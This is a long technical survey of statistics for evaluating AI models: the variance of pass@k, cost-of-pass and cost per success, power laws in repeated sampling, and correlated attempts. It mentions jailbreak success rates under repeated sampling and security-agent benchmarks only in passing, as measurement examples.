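Unbiased estimates can still be very imprecise. In *Don't Pass@k*, Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025) objected that evaluators had no closed-form expression for the variance of pass@k and had to approximate it by resampling. Milletarì and Kundu (2026) have since derived an exact formula in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, and *One Success Isn't Reliability* gives an equivalent one for its benchmark of business tasks. Both formulas rest on the theory of averages over overlapping groups, which dates from the 1940s.

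For the task with 2 successes in 20 attempts, the formula gives pass@5 a standard error of about 0.23, so the estimate of 0.447 is compatible with almost any value from 0 to 0.9. Averaging over tasks greatly reduces the standard error. If all 164 HumanEval problems had a solve rate of 0.1 and 20 attempts each, the standard error of the benchmark's pass@5 would be about 1.8 percentage points.

The error for a single task also depends on how close k is to n. At k = 20 there is only one group, so the estimate is 1 if any attempt succeeded and 0 otherwise, and its standard error rises to 0.33. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *MaP*, give a simpler approximation of the standard error for large n. In the example, it works well at k = 5, giving 0.22, but badly at k = 20, giving 0.18. *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (2026) recommends setting n to between two and four times k, which seems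 sensible for a benchmark average but gives too few attempts for conclusions about one task.

More attempts can't make up for a small number of tasks if the aim is to generalise to other tasks. Milletarì and Kundu illustrate this with an artificial benchmark of 20 tasks and 20 attempts per task. Treating all 400 attempts as independent gives the average solve rate a standard error of 0.025, while allowing for differences between tasks gives 0.073.

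Hariri and colleagues argue that evaluators should stop ranking models by pass@k. They compared eleven models on four sets of competition mathematics problems, with 80 attempts per problem, and counted the attempts each metric needed before its ranking settled. On one set, pass@k needed about 70 attempts on average and their own Bayesian method about 44. On two others, rankings by pass@k often failed to settle within 80 attempts. Their method produces the same ranking as average accuracy.

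This is good evidence that pass@k is a noisy way to identify the most accurate model. However, the reference ranking was based on average accuracy over all 80 attempts, which favours metrics that estimate accuracy. One model can be better with a single attempt and another with eight, in which case a ranking by pass@8 should differ from the reference even with unlimited data.

### Use and misuse

Many papers that present the formula never use it for k > 1. *PythonSaga* (2024) notes that results for most code models are reported only for k = 1, where the estimator reduces to c/n. *CodeForge-MA* (2026) defines its main metric with the HumanEval formula and then sets k to 1. The number of attempts used to estimate pass@1 also varies. The StarCoder evaluation, for example, used 200 per problem for open models and 20 for models available only through a paid API.

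Others have found new uses for larger k. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (Walder and Karkhanis, 2025) uses pass@k as a training objective. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards each attempt separately, which improves pass@1. Their method rewards a set of attempts for containing a good one, in the hope that the model explores more and eventually solves harder problems. Wang and colleagues use pass@16 to get a steadier measure of a model's progress during training. Used alone, it made scores rise more consistently with training in eight of twelve comparisons and less consistently in the other four.

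*Pdb or Not to Be* (2026) extends pass@k to a team of k different agents that make one attempt each. Its estimator multiplies the agents' observed failure rates together and subtracts the product from 1. It resembles the plug-in estimate, which multiplies a single noisy failure rate by itself, but it is unbiased because each agent's failure rate comes from a separate set of attempts.

Brooker (2026), in *Pass@k is Mostly Bunk*, complains that the metric is "exponentially forgiving". If success means rolling a 20 on a twenty-sided die, pass@100 is 99.4%, although each roll succeeds only 5% of the time. Brooker thinks people who use agents care more about whether every attempt works, and accepts pass@k only for simple tasks with reliable checkers and no human in the loop. The criticism is fair when a developer chooses a large k and reports nothing else. The expected number of attempts per success,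 which is 20 for the die, is harder to abuse this way because there is no k to choose.

*Beyond Pass@k* (Jiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the error of counting the unit tests in one submission as separate attempts. In its example, two programs each pass 40% of their tests, one passing 4 of 10 and the other 2 of 5. The formula then gives a pass@5 of 0.976 for the first and 1.000 for the second, even though each program is a single failed attempt. Tests of one program aren't independent samples from the model, and drawing more of them can't make a broken program work.

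In a simulation with three invented agents, the error inflated scores by 0.85 to 0.97. Jiang and colleagues present it as a flaw in current practice, but they demonstrate it with a function in their own evaluation software, so it's unclear how common it is elsewhere. Their small trial on five real software problems does show that passing tests differs from solving tasks, since a coding agent passed an average of 80% of the hidden tests but solved only one problem. They call the corrected metric reliability@k, an unfortunate name because it still requires only one success in k attempts.

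### Attempts that cost different amounts

When k is high, pass@k can hide a large reduction in the number of attempts a task needs. Milletarì and Kundu compared Qwen-3.8-27b before and after reinforcement learning on five groups of business tasks. Training raised the average solve rate in every group, by between 4 and 15 percentage points. The overall difference was no longer statistically significant at pass@5 and had almost disappeared by pass@20. They conclude that training mostly made the model more consistent at tasks it could already solve. That consistency is still valuable to someone who pays for each attempt. If a task's solve rate rises from 0.3 to 0.6, pass@20 is over 99.9% both before and after, but the expected number of attempts falls from 3.3 to 1.7.

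Neither pass@k nor the expected number of attempts accounts for how many tokens each attempt uses. This matters little when every attempt is a short Python function, but an agent's attempt may involve dozens of tool calls, and failed attempts may be much longer than successful ones. In the earlier example of model A, failures that ran to a token cap raised the number of tokens needed per success from 50,000 to 170,000, but pass@k would be the same in both cases for every k.

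## Cost-of-pass: the expected price of a correct answer

Cost-of-pass is a measure that does include the cost of failures. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, define it as the mean cost of one attempt at a problem, C, divided by the solve rate on that problem, R:

cost-of-pass = C / R.

Suppose tokens cost $10 per million. Model A from the earlier example uses 10,000 tokens per attempt and succeeds 20% of the time, so it costs $0.10 per attempt and $0.50 per working program. If a model never solves the problem, R is zero and the cost-of-pass is infinite.

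Erol and colleagues derive the measure from production economics. Michael Farrell's 1957 theory compares a firm with the lowest cost at which anyone could make the same output, and later economists allowed the output to be partly random. Erol and colleagues treat a language model as a producer whose input is tokens and whose partly random output is correct answers.

### Expected runtime in dollars

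The result is the same formula that Auger and Hansen reached for optimisers. Let p be the solve rate, and let C₁ and C₀ be the mean costs of a successful and a failed attempt. Then

ERT = C₁ + ((1 − p)/p) × C₀

= (p × C₁ + (1 − p) × C₀) / p

= C / p.

The numerator in the second line is the mean cost of an attempt, whether it succeeds or fails. Erol and colleagues derive the same result more directly from the fact that independent attempts take 1/p tries on average and each costs C. The estimate is also the same as COCO's shortcut, with dollars in place of function evaluations, because dividing average spending per attempt by the share of attempts that succeeded gives total spending divided by successes.

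To estimate C and R, an evaluator runs the model several times independently on each problem, with the same prompt and settings, so that only the random sampling differs. The cost of an attempt is the number of input and output tokens times their respective prices, plus any other charges, such as fees for outside tools.

The cost-of-pass experiments meet most of the conditions for simulated restarts. A success is an answer that matches the answer key, and every attempt starts afresh. The models ran with their default output limits, so most attempts presumably finished without being cut off. The ratio is calculated for each problem before averaging, so attempts on easy and hard problems are not pooled. However, the requirement of at least one success is often not met.

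### Ten models and a human fallback

Erol and colleagues deal with problems that no model solves by adding a human expert, whom they assume to be almost always right. The *frontier cost-of-pass* of a problem is the lowest expected price of a correct answer from any available model or the expert. It stays finite when every model fails, because the expert's fee then applies.

They tested ten models in three classes. Lightweight models, such as Llama-3.1-8B, cost less than $1 per million tokens. Large models included GPT-4o, and reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, included o1 and o3-mini. All ten came out between May 2024 and January 2025, so the prices below are out of date. Each model made eight attempts at up to 128 problems from each of six datasets. The table shows the average frontier value when the buyer can choose between one model and the expert.

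| Dataset | Expert alone | Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-4o | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | $0.02 | $0.00005 | $0.0023 | $0.0011 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | $3.50 | $0.19 | $0.17 | $0.11 |
| BBQ (questions testing social bias) | $0.10 | $0.027 | $0.006 | $0.011 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | $58 | $18.58 | $14.07 | $8.18 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | $12 | $3.38 | $0.96 | $0.76 |
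| AIME 2024 (harder competition mathematics) | $20 | $15.33 | $14.01 | $2.03 |

The expert's fee accounts for almost all of the AIME values. Llama-3.1-8B failed all eight attempts on 23 of the 2024 contest's 30 problems, and sending those 23 to a $20 expert costs an average of 23 × $20 / 30 = $15.33 per problem. This equals the model's value to the cent, because its own attempts cost about $0.0002 each. o3-mini failed all eight attempts on only three problems, so the fee makes up $2.00 of its $2.03, and its own attempts make up the rest. The fall from about $15 to about $2 therefore mostly reflects o3-mini's higher coverage.

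Erol and colleagues also repeated the calculation with Indian wages, which cut the expert's AIME fee to $4.55 and o3-mini's value to $0.49, although the model was the same.

The fees are rough. The fee for GPQA Diamond is the experts' $100 hourly rate multiplied by about 35 minutes, which is how long skilled non-experts spent on a question. The frontier is also calculated as if the buyer already knows which problems to send to the expert, but a real buyer finds out by paying for failed attempts. Eight failed attempts on AIME would cost about 16 cents with o3-mini and about $4 with o1, which costs $0.52 per attempt.

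Eight attempts are too few to tell a hard problem from an impossible one. A model with a true solve rate of 5% fails all eight about two times in three, and the expert's fee then replaces what may be a cost of a few cents. Erol and colleagues calculated confidence intervals by resampling the recorded attempts with replacement. If only one of eight attempts succeeded, the resampled set misses it about a third of the time, so resampling tends to send more problems to the expert. On GPQA Diamond, Llama-3.1-8B's value of $18.58 lies below its 95% interval of $23.11 to $28.09. Using the midpoints of the intervals instead left the rankings nearly unchanged, so the comparisons between models seem more reliable than the dollar amounts.

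### Why majority voting shows no gain

Erol and colleagues also asked whether spending more on each answer lowers the frontier cost for the lightweight and large models. One technique was majority voting, in which the model answers three or four times and returns the most common answer. It produced no gain on any of the six datasets.

That outcome follows from the definition. Voting over k independent attempts costs k × C, and its success rate can't exceed pass@k, which is at most k × p, so the cost per success is at least (k × C)/(k × p), or C/p, which is what plain retrying costs. By the same argument, no method that makes k independent attempts and then picks one can cost less per success than retrying. Retrying until success requires a buyer who can recognise a right answer, and such a buyer has no use for a vote. The zeros are therefore poor evidence for the paper's conclusion that better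 models, rather than inference-time techniques, have driven costs down.

This argument doesn't cover self-refinement, in which a model criticises and revises its own answer, because the revision depends on the first draft. Self-refinement lowered the frontier cost by 24.9% on GPQA Diamond and 6.7% on BBQ, and had no effect on the other four datasets. TALE-EP, which has the model estimate how many tokens it needs and keep to that budget, did better, lowering the frontier cost by 66.6% on GSM8K, 50% on GPQA Diamond and 16.6% on AIME.

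Some of these gains look like simple fractions (a quarter, two-thirds, a half, a sixth), most likely because a technique solved one or two of the few problems that had previously gone to the expert. A fresh set of eight attempts could solve that many by luck.

### Prices since early 2025

Erol and colleagues fitted curves in which the frontier cost-of-pass halved every 2.6 months on MATH-500 and every 7.1 months on AIME between May 2024 and February 2025. *The Price of Progress* (2025) converts these rates to annual decreases of 24.5-fold and 3.23-fold.

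A newer report for the research group Epoch AI, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), leaves out the human expert. It tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks and found that this cost has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. This is a fixed-target measurement, but the target is a benchmark score rather than a solved problem. In an example from the report, quoted in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026), scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond cost about $0.30 per question with OpenAI's o3 in January 2025 and about $0.0004 with GPT-5.6 Luna in mid-2026. Dividing by 0.75 gives the cost per correct answer, which fell from about $0.40 to about $0.0005.

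The size of the drop depends heavily on the starting point. In Erol and colleagues' runs, o3-mini scored 72% on a sample of the same benchmark for about one cent per question. Measured from o3-mini, the drop to Luna is about 25-fold rather than 725-fold.

Agents still cost dollars per success on long tasks. In *HealthAgentBench* (2026), a set of 75 healthcare tasks, Claude Sonnet 5.5 succeeded on 38 for $136.15 and Claude Opus 5.5 on 43 for $353.89. That is $3.58 per success for Sonnet and $8.23 for Opus. Choosing Opus over Sonnet adds five successes at about $44 each. Sonnet is the better buy only if the user can do without those five or could get them by running Sonnet again.

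Token prices are a poor guide to these costs. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (2026) compares agents tied near the top of the 89-task Terminal-Bench benchmark. Among the four with list prices, the median cost of a run ranged from $0.44 to $2.47, and the cheapest agent used the model with the highest price per token. Agents with tied pass rates often differed in cost per success, but when they ran in the same software, the differences mostly reflected token prices and wordiness rather than ability.

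### Security agents at $1.16 per challenge

*Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) calculates a cost per solved challenge for hacking agents on Cybench, a set of 39 challenges in which the agent must break into or decode something to find a hidden string. Each model tried every challenge three times, with up to three submissions per attempt and a spending cap of $2.10. GPT-5.5 had the highest success rate, 94.1%, at a cost of $42.47. The paper divides that cost by 36.7 "solved-equivalent" challenges (94.1% of 39) to get $1.16 per solved challenge.

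However, the bill appears to cover all three rounds of attempts, while the 36.7 is the average number of successes in one round. Claude Opus 4.8's bill was $94.58, which is more than the $81.90 that 39 attempts could cost under the cap. GPT-5.5 succeeded in about 110 of its 117 attempts, so its cost per successful attempt was about $0.39. That is the figure to compare with an expected runtime or with other papers' costs per success. The same factor of three applies to the other models, so their order doesn't change. (Neither figure is the expected price of any particular challenge, because both pool challenges of different difficulty.)

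GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest cost per solve, at $0.42, even though it refused 106 of its 117 attempts and succeeded in only 9.4%. Its total bill was just $1.55. *CarryOn* (2026), which measures cost per success for agents on long tasks, cautions that a low total cost can reflect early failure. Including the failures barely raises Sol's cost per solve, because refusing costs almost nothing. If Sol refuses the same challenge every time, retrying won't solve it, and a cost-of-pass calculated separately for each challenge would be infinite for that one.

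The cost per solve also depends on the spending cap. Kassianik and colleagues replayed DeepSeek v4 Flash's attempts as if the cap had been $0.80. The success rate fell from 86.4% to 76.1%, and the cost per solve fell from $1.45 to $1.03. The four solved-equivalents lost under the lower cap had therefore cost about $4.60 each. An evaluator can lower the cost per success by setting a tight cap and giving up on the hard challenges.

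Leaving out failures altogether can be far more misleading. Anthropic reported that the run in which Claude Mythos Preview found its most critical bug in the operating system OpenBSD cost under $50, but that run was one of a thousand, which together cost just under $20,000. Nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed, so the cost of looking for that bug was closer to $20,000, although the runs also produced several dozen other findings.

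### A buyer who can check and retry

Cost-of-pass suits a buyer who can recognise success cheaply and try again after a failure, such as a programmer with a good test suite or a mathematician with a proof checker. These buyers can use it to choose a model.

Cost-of-pass is much less useful when checking is expensive. Erol and colleagues show this with a model that picks answers to GPQA Diamond at random. With four options, a guess is right a quarter of the time, so the guesser's cost-of-pass is four times the price of a guess, or $0.00021. The best real model in their comparison, o1, has a frontier value of $8.07. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because the guesser seems to be given a solve rate of exactly one in four. Eight actual guesses would all miss on about 10% of the questions, and the expert's fee for those would add about $5.80, which would still leave the guesser cheaper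 than o1.

Adding the cost of checking, V, to every attempt changes the measure to (C + V)/R. If a scientist charges $5 to check each answer, the guesser costs $20 per correct answer, while o1, at $0.25 per attempt and a solve rate of 74%, costs about $7. Erol and colleagues note that their framework can include such costs, but their main results leave them out. HealthAgentBench's totals also exclude the cost of judging the answers. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends including verification in the cost per success. If the checker makes mistakes, adding its price isn't enough, because some of the answers it accepts are wrong.

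Two models with the same cost-of-pass can also carry very different risks. Suppose one model costs $1 per attempt and succeeds 10% of the time, while another costs $9 and succeeds 90% of the time. Both have an expected cost of $10 per success, but about one buyer in twenty will pay more than $28 with the first. If each attempt takes an hour and the buyer has four hours, the first model has a 34% chance of succeeding in sequential attempts, while the second has a 90% chance within the first hour. Running ten attempts in parallel would give the first model a 65% chance within an hour. Erol and colleagues acknowledge that the measure ignores variance, and note that majority voting can look much better when the measure uses time instead of money, because the votes can run in parallel.

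Finally, dollars are a less stable unit than function evaluations, because a provider can halve a model's cost-of-pass by halving its price. Counting tokens avoids this, but *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* argues that tokens aren't comparable across models or providers, and recommends reporting dollar costs with the price list attached. It's probably best to report both, listing input and output tokens separately for every attempt so that anyone can recalculate the cost when prices change.

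## Pooling easy and hard tasks: ten thousand samples per problem

Unlike cost-of-pass, a cost per success that pools all the attempts on a benchmark can be far too low for the hard tasks.

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, recorded enough attempts to show how widely difficulty can vary. They drew 10,000 independent samples for each problem in four sets of mathematics and programming problems. For SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 issues from GitHub software projects, they made 250 attempts per issue with a coding agent that used the model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct.

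Coverage on SWE-bench Lite rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. At the time, the best system solved 43% in a single attempt. On the MATH problems, the tiny Pythia-160M went from 0.27% to 57%. But no Pythia model solved any of a set of competitive programming problems, even with 10,000 samples per problem. These models are long out of date, but researchers still use the logs to study repeated sampling.

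The SWE-bench Lite issues vary widely in difficulty. Five attempts per issue solved 29.6% of them. If every issue had a solve rate of 15.9%, five attempts would solve 58% and 250 would solve practically all. Pooling gives one success per 6.3 attempts, but 44% of the issues had no success in 250 attempts.

The same gap appears in the costs. At $0.0072 per attempt, DeepSeek's pooled cost per success was about 4.5 cents. Five attempts on every issue cost $10.80 and solved about 89 different issues, or 12 cents per solved issue, because many of the successes were repeat solutions to the same easy issues. That was still much cheaper than one attempt per issue with GPT-4o, which cost $39 and solved 72.

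### Exponential on each task, a power law on average

On a task with solve rate p, the miss rate after k attempts, (1 − p)^k, falls exponentially. If p is 1%, every further 69 attempts halve it. Whole benchmarks improve much more slowly. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explain why the average miss rate often falls as a power law, in proportion to k^(−a). With an exponent a of 0.35, halving the miss rate takes about seven times as many attempts, and halving it again takes seven times as many as that. (Strictly, they fit the power law to −log(pass@k), which is almost equal to the miss rate once the miss rate is small.)

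This happens because repeated sampling solves the easy tasks first. After k attempts, the unsolved tasks are mostly those with solve rates below about 1/k, so further progress depends on how many such tasks the benchmark contains. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the average follows a power law with exponent a exactly when the density of solve rates p near zero is proportional to p^(a − 1). When a is below 1, the density grows without limit as p approaches zero.

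This also explains an exception in a jailbreaking experiment, where testers repeatedly tried to get several models to comply with harmful requests. The miss rate for Llama 3 8B fell faster than any power law. The testers had succeeded on every prompt for that model within their limit of 10,000 attempts, so there was no tail of nearly impossible prompts to slow the fall in the average miss rate.

Schaeffer and colleagues confirm the exponential fall by plotting estimated pass@k for each problem, but these plots are weaker evidence than they look. The estimator uses only the number of successes, so it would produce almost the same curve even if the attempts were not independent. Kazdan and colleagues prove that a problem's estimate at one value of k determines its estimates at all the others. The better argument for the exponential fall is that the samples were independent by design.

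### Two tasks and three averages

A model that solves one task at a rate of 0.5 and another at a rate of 0.01 needs 2 attempts on average to solve the first and 100 to solve the second. The arithmetic mean of these two numbers is 51, and their geometric mean is √(2 × 100), or about 14. If the evaluator pools equal numbers of attempts on both tasks, the average solve rate is 0.255, which gives 1/0.255, or about 3.9, attempts per success.

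Simulated restarts on the pooled attempts also give 3.9. After a failure on the hard task, the simulation has an even chance of drawing its next attempt from the easy task. COCO relies on instances being similar, but here 98% of the simulated runtimes end with a success on the easy task.

| Attempts | Easy task solved | Hard task solved | Average of the two (pass@k) | Simulated restarts finished |
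|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1% | 26% | 26% |
| 4 | 94% | 4% | 49% | 69% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 10% | 55% | 95% |
| 100 | 100% | 63% | 82% | 100% |

The pooled figure is the correct expected number of attempts for someone who wants a success on any task, such as a criminal trying one attack on each of thousands of servers or a laboratory collecting correct solutions to use as training data. The owner of one particular server needs the expected number of attempts to break into that server, which may be 2 or 100 but is not 3.9.

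### When the expected number of attempts is infinite

The mean of the expected runtimes has a different weakness, because hard tasks can dominate it. In the example, the hard task accounts for 50 of the 51 units. If solve rates are spread widely enough, the mean is infinite even if every task is solvable.

To see this, suppose that solve rates follow a Beta(a, b) distribution, which has the density

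p^(a − 1) × (1 − p)^(b − 1) / B(a, b)

for p between 0 and 1. B(a, b) is the constant that makes the total probability 1, and a small value of a means many tasks with solve rates near zero. Multiplying the density by 1/p, the expected number of attempts on a task, lowers the first exponent by one, so the mean over tasks is

E[1/p] = B(a − 1, b) / B(a, b) = (a + b − 1) / (a − 1), for a > 1.

If a is 1 or less, the integral diverges near zero and the mean is infinite. Pass@k never has this problem. It equals

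pass@k = 1 − B(a, b + k) / B(a, b),

which lies between 0 and 1 for every k. The two results fit together because the expected number of attempts is the sum of the miss rates, 1 − pass@k, over all k. For large k, the miss rate is proportional to k^(−a), and a sum of such terms is finite only if a is greater than 1.

The simplest case is a uniform distribution, where a and b are both 1 and pass@k is k/(k + 1). Half the tasks succeed on the first attempt, and 99% succeed within 99 attempts. Yet the expected number of attempts is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which is infinite.

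The fitted exponents are well below 1. For seven Pythia models on MATH, Schaeffer and colleagues report values from 0.19 for the smallest to 0.37 for the largest. Their values for jailbreaking six other models range from 0.26 to 0.49. Levi (2024), in *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws*, finds a typical value of about 0.35 for mathematics and coding tasks. *More Bang for the Buck* reports 0.34 for a small Llama model on HumanEval and 0.12 for the DeepSeek agent on SWE-bench Lite. Under any of these fits, the mean expected number of attempts is infinite.

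A real benchmark has a finite number of tasks, so its mean is finite if none of them is impossible. But the mean depends mostly on the hardest few tasks and on how many tasks the benchmark has. With an exponent of 0.35, doubling the number of tasks typically multiplies the mean by about 3.6, because the hardest task in a larger set is likely to be harder.

### The tail is an extrapolation

Nobody has observed an infinite mean number of attempts. The exponents are fitted to solve rates high enough to measure, and 10,000 attempts per task can't distinguish a solve rate of one in a million from zero. If one task in a thousand had that solve rate, removing those tasks would change pass@k by at most about a tenth of a percentage point at any k, but would lower the mean by about 1,000 attempts. A good fit to the pass@k curve is therefore very weak evidence about the mean.

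*What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) shows that n attempts per task can determine only the first n moments of the distribution of solve rates, however many tasks are tested. These moments are the averages of p, p² and so on up to p^n, where p is a task's solve rate. Pass@k for k greater than n also depends on higher moments, so two distributions can fit the same records perfectly and still give different values for it.

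*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) reports that, in an experiment on eight-digit multiplication, some models' miss rates stopped improving after 8 to 16 attempts, while others kept falling throughout the recorded range. A power law fitted to the first eight attempts would have been badly wrong about the first group. Levi allows for such a plateau by adding a maximum pass@k to the formula. If that maximum is below 100%, some tasks are impossible and the mean is infinite whatever the exponent.

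Levi also fits the same curves with a different model, in which all tasks are alike but successive attempts become less and less independent. The average curve alone is not enough to distinguish the two explanations. Unequal difficulty is a much better explanation for the logs from Brown and colleagues, because they sampled every attempt separately with the same prompt and settings.

Checker errors also matter more in the tail, where a measured solve rate of one in a thousand may just be the rate at which the checker accepts wrong solutions. Brown and colleagues found that 34 of the 300 SWE-bench Lite issues had tests that could pass and fail the same solution on different runs, so a wrong solution may eventually pass by luck. In their sample of school mathematics problems, Llama-3-70B-Instruct solved all but one problem within 10,000 attempts, and the answer key for that problem was wrong.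 The smaller Llama-3-8B-Instruct sometimes reached the key's wrong answer by mistake and was marked correct.

### Predicting pass@k from fewer attempts

Evaluators can rarely run 10,000 attempts per task, so Kazdan and colleagues tried to predict pass@k at large k from far fewer. The usual method fits a straight line to the logarithms of the pass@k estimates and extends it. They object that these estimates are not independent and differ in precision, which violates the assumptions of ordinary regression. A power law may also hold only at large k, where the evaluator has no data. In their tests, the extended lines often predicted pass rates above 100%.

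Their own method has two parts:

1. It gives the next attempt to the problem with the fewest successes so far, choosing the one with the fewest attempts if there is a tie. Attempts therefore go to the hard problems, which determine pass@k at large k.
2. It fits a beta distribution directly to the numbers of attempts and successes, and uses the formula above to calculate pass@k.

They tested it on logs of coding, mathematics and jailbreaking attempts, with 10,000 attempts per problem as the reference. In one comparison, each method had 10,000 attempts in total, or about 80 per problem. The beta fit came closest to the reference values across models and datasets, while the earlier distribution-fitting method from Schaeffer and colleagues tended to underestimate success at large k. On the real logs, it was hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the choice of problems and how much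 from the better fit.

This is useful for a developer who wants to know how often a jailbreak will succeed when users can try it a thousand times, but it doesn't make the expected number of attempts a usable measure. A beta distribution gives no probability to a solve rate of exactly zero, so its predicted pass@k always approaches 100% as k grows. Kazdan and colleagues illustrate the problem with an artificial benchmark in which half the problems have a solve rate of 0.3 and the other half are impossible. Spreading attempts evenly makes the prediction too high, because the fit treats impossible problems as hard but solvable. Concentrating attempts on the unsolved problems corrects this much faster. They also acknowledge that their reference data can't resolve solve rates below one in 10,000, and that frontier developers need predictions for values of k several orders of magnitude larger.

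### Moving on after a failure

Switching tasks after a failure can be sensible when many tasks share one budget. *More Bang for the Buck* calls its version of this strategy Reset-and-Discard. The procedure tries every task once, discards the solved ones, and repeats with the rest. The paper measures the result by *coverage@cost*, the expected number of different tasks solved within a given total budget.

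The strategy works because a failure is evidence that a task is hard. If solve rates follow a Beta(a, b) distribution, the next attempt at a task that has already failed n times succeeds with probability a/(a + b + n). If solve rates are uniform between 0 and 1 (a = b = 1), that probability falls from 50% on the first attempt to 1% after 98 failures. The paper proves that, for any distribution of solve rates, switching tasks after every attempt is at least as good as switching less often.

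Its experiment on SWE-bench Lite reuses the DeepSeek logs for the 266 issues with reliable tests. It compares Reset-and-Discard with working on each issue until the agent solves it. The third column below gives the number of attempts per issue solved.

| Share of issues solved | Attempts with Reset-and-Discard | Attempts per solved issue | Attempts when staying with each issue |
|---|---|---|---|
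| 5% | 95 | 7 | 3,340 |
| 10% | 182 | 7 | 6,448 |
| 15% | 293 | 7 | 9,576 |
| 20% | 536 | 10 | 13,044 |
| 25% | 922 | 14 | 16,165 |

The average solve rate on these issues is 14.4%, so the pooled average is 6.9 attempts per success. Reset-and-Discard achieves that average only during its first round, when every attempt is on an untried issue. After that, the easy issues start to run out, and raising the share of issues solved from 20% to 25% takes about 29 attempts per additional issue.

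The savings of 17 to 36 times look large mainly because the alternative strategy spends all 250 recorded attempts on an issue that the agent never solves. In a similar simulation on HumanEval, a checker that made errors 2% of the time in each direction raised that strategy's true coverage from 9.3% to 15.5% after an average of one attempt per problem, because wrongly accepted answers let it leave hard problems sooner.

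A simple limit on attempts per task would remove most of the difference. Giving each of the 266 issues up to four attempts, and stopping after a success, would take about 920 attempts and solve about 25% of the issues. Four rounds of Reset-and-Discard would make exactly the same attempts in a different order. The advantage of Reset-and-Discard over the limit is that it solves the easy issues first, which matters if the money may run out at any moment.

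### What to report for a mixed benchmark

The next table compares four summaries for three invented benchmarks. The third benchmark's solve rates are drawn from a Beta(0.35, 5) distribution, which is consistent with Levi's fits and gives a pass@100 of 66% and a pass@10,000 of 93%.

| Attempts needed | Solve rates 0.5 and 0.01 | Uniform solve rates | Beta(0.35, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled, per success | 3.9 | 2 | 15 |
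| Median for a randomly chosen task | 5 | 1 | 30 |
| Geometric mean of expected attempts | 14 | 2.7 | 95 |
| Mean of expected attempts | 51 | infinite | infinite |

The geometric mean is a good way to compare two models on tasks that both can solve. It gives halving the runtime on a hard task the same weight as halving it on an easy one, and it is finite for every beta distribution. But, as with optimiser runtimes, it can't be used to set a budget. Solving both tasks in the first benchmark takes 102 units on average, while twice the geometric mean is only 28. The geometric mean also has no finite estimate if any task has no recorded success, and 44% of the issues in SWE-bench Lite had none after 250 attempts.

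Reporting the whole distribution avoids this difficulty. An evaluator simulating restarts should draw attempts only from the same task, then average the resulting curves over tasks. If the evaluator uses the unbiased estimator from Chen and colleagues instead of redrawing attempts, that average is the ordinary pass@k curve. It can be read as the share of tasks that need at most k attempts. For the DeepSeek agent, about 16% of the issues need one attempt, 30% need at most five and 56% need at most 250. The median is therefore between 5 and 250, and the remaining 44% need more than 250 attempts or are impossible. These figures require no assumption about the tail.

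It's best to publish the numbers of attempts and successes for every task along with the curve. Readers can then calculate whichever average they need and see how many attempts any one task took per success.

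## How many samples are independent

Pass@k and expected runtime both assume that attempts at a task are independent. In benchmark logs, attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together. This may be only because some tasks are harder than others, so it does not by itself show that the assumption is wrong.

Simulated restarts on a task require *conditional independence*, meaning that attempts are independent given the task's solve rate. Even when attempts are independent in this sense, an evaluator may learn very little about the whole benchmark from many attempts on a few tasks.

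### Why independent attempts look alike

The earlier model solves one task at a rate of 0.5 and another at 0.01. Suppose one of the two tasks is picked at random and the model tries it twice. The first attempt has a 25.5% chance of success. If it succeeds, the task is almost certainly the easy one, and the second attempt succeeds 49% of the time. If it fails, the second succeeds 17% of the time. The first attempt only provides evidence about which task was picked and has no influence on the second.

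The *intraclass correlation*, r, is the difference between those two chances, or 0.32 in this example. It is 0 if all tasks have the same solve rate, and 1 if the model always solves some tasks and never solves the rest. With an average solve rate of s,

r = (variance of solve rates between tasks) / (s × (1 − s)).

It follows that after one failure on a randomly chosen task, the next attempt succeeds with probability s × (1 − r).

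Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, assume that attempts are *exchangeable*, which is a weaker assumption than independence. Attempts are exchangeable if shuffling their order doesn't change the probability of any pattern of outcomes. Bruno de Finetti proved that an exchangeable sequence that could go on forever behaves as if a solve rate were drawn at random and every attempt were then made independently at that rate. In a benchmark log, the choice of task determines the solve rate.

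The correlation reduces how much n attempts at a task tell an evaluator about the average solve rate. The variance of the observed share of successes is s(1 − s)/n for independent attempts. Here each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs of attempts adds a covariance of r × s(1 − s), which multiplies that variance by 1 + (n − 1)r. The *effective sample size* is therefore

n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

If r is 0.5, two attempts count as 1.33 independent ones and ten count as 1.8. The effective sample size never exceeds 1/r, which is 2 here, however large n becomes. The formula comes from Leslie Kish's work on surveys, where members of the same household tend to give similar answers.

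### Ten thousand attempts worth about two

Bay and Yearick estimated r from Brown and colleagues' logs of 10,000 samples per problem. The last column of the table shows s × (1 − r), calculated from their figures.

| Problems and model | Average solve rate | r | Ceiling, 1/r | Chance of success after one failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama-3-8B | 77% | 0.47 | 2.1 | 41% |
| GSM8K, Llama-3-70B | 93% | 0.41 | 2.5 | 55% |
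| MATH, Llama-3-8B | 27% | 0.48 | 2.1 | 14% |
| MATH, Llama-3-70B | 48% | 0.61 | 1.6 | 19% |

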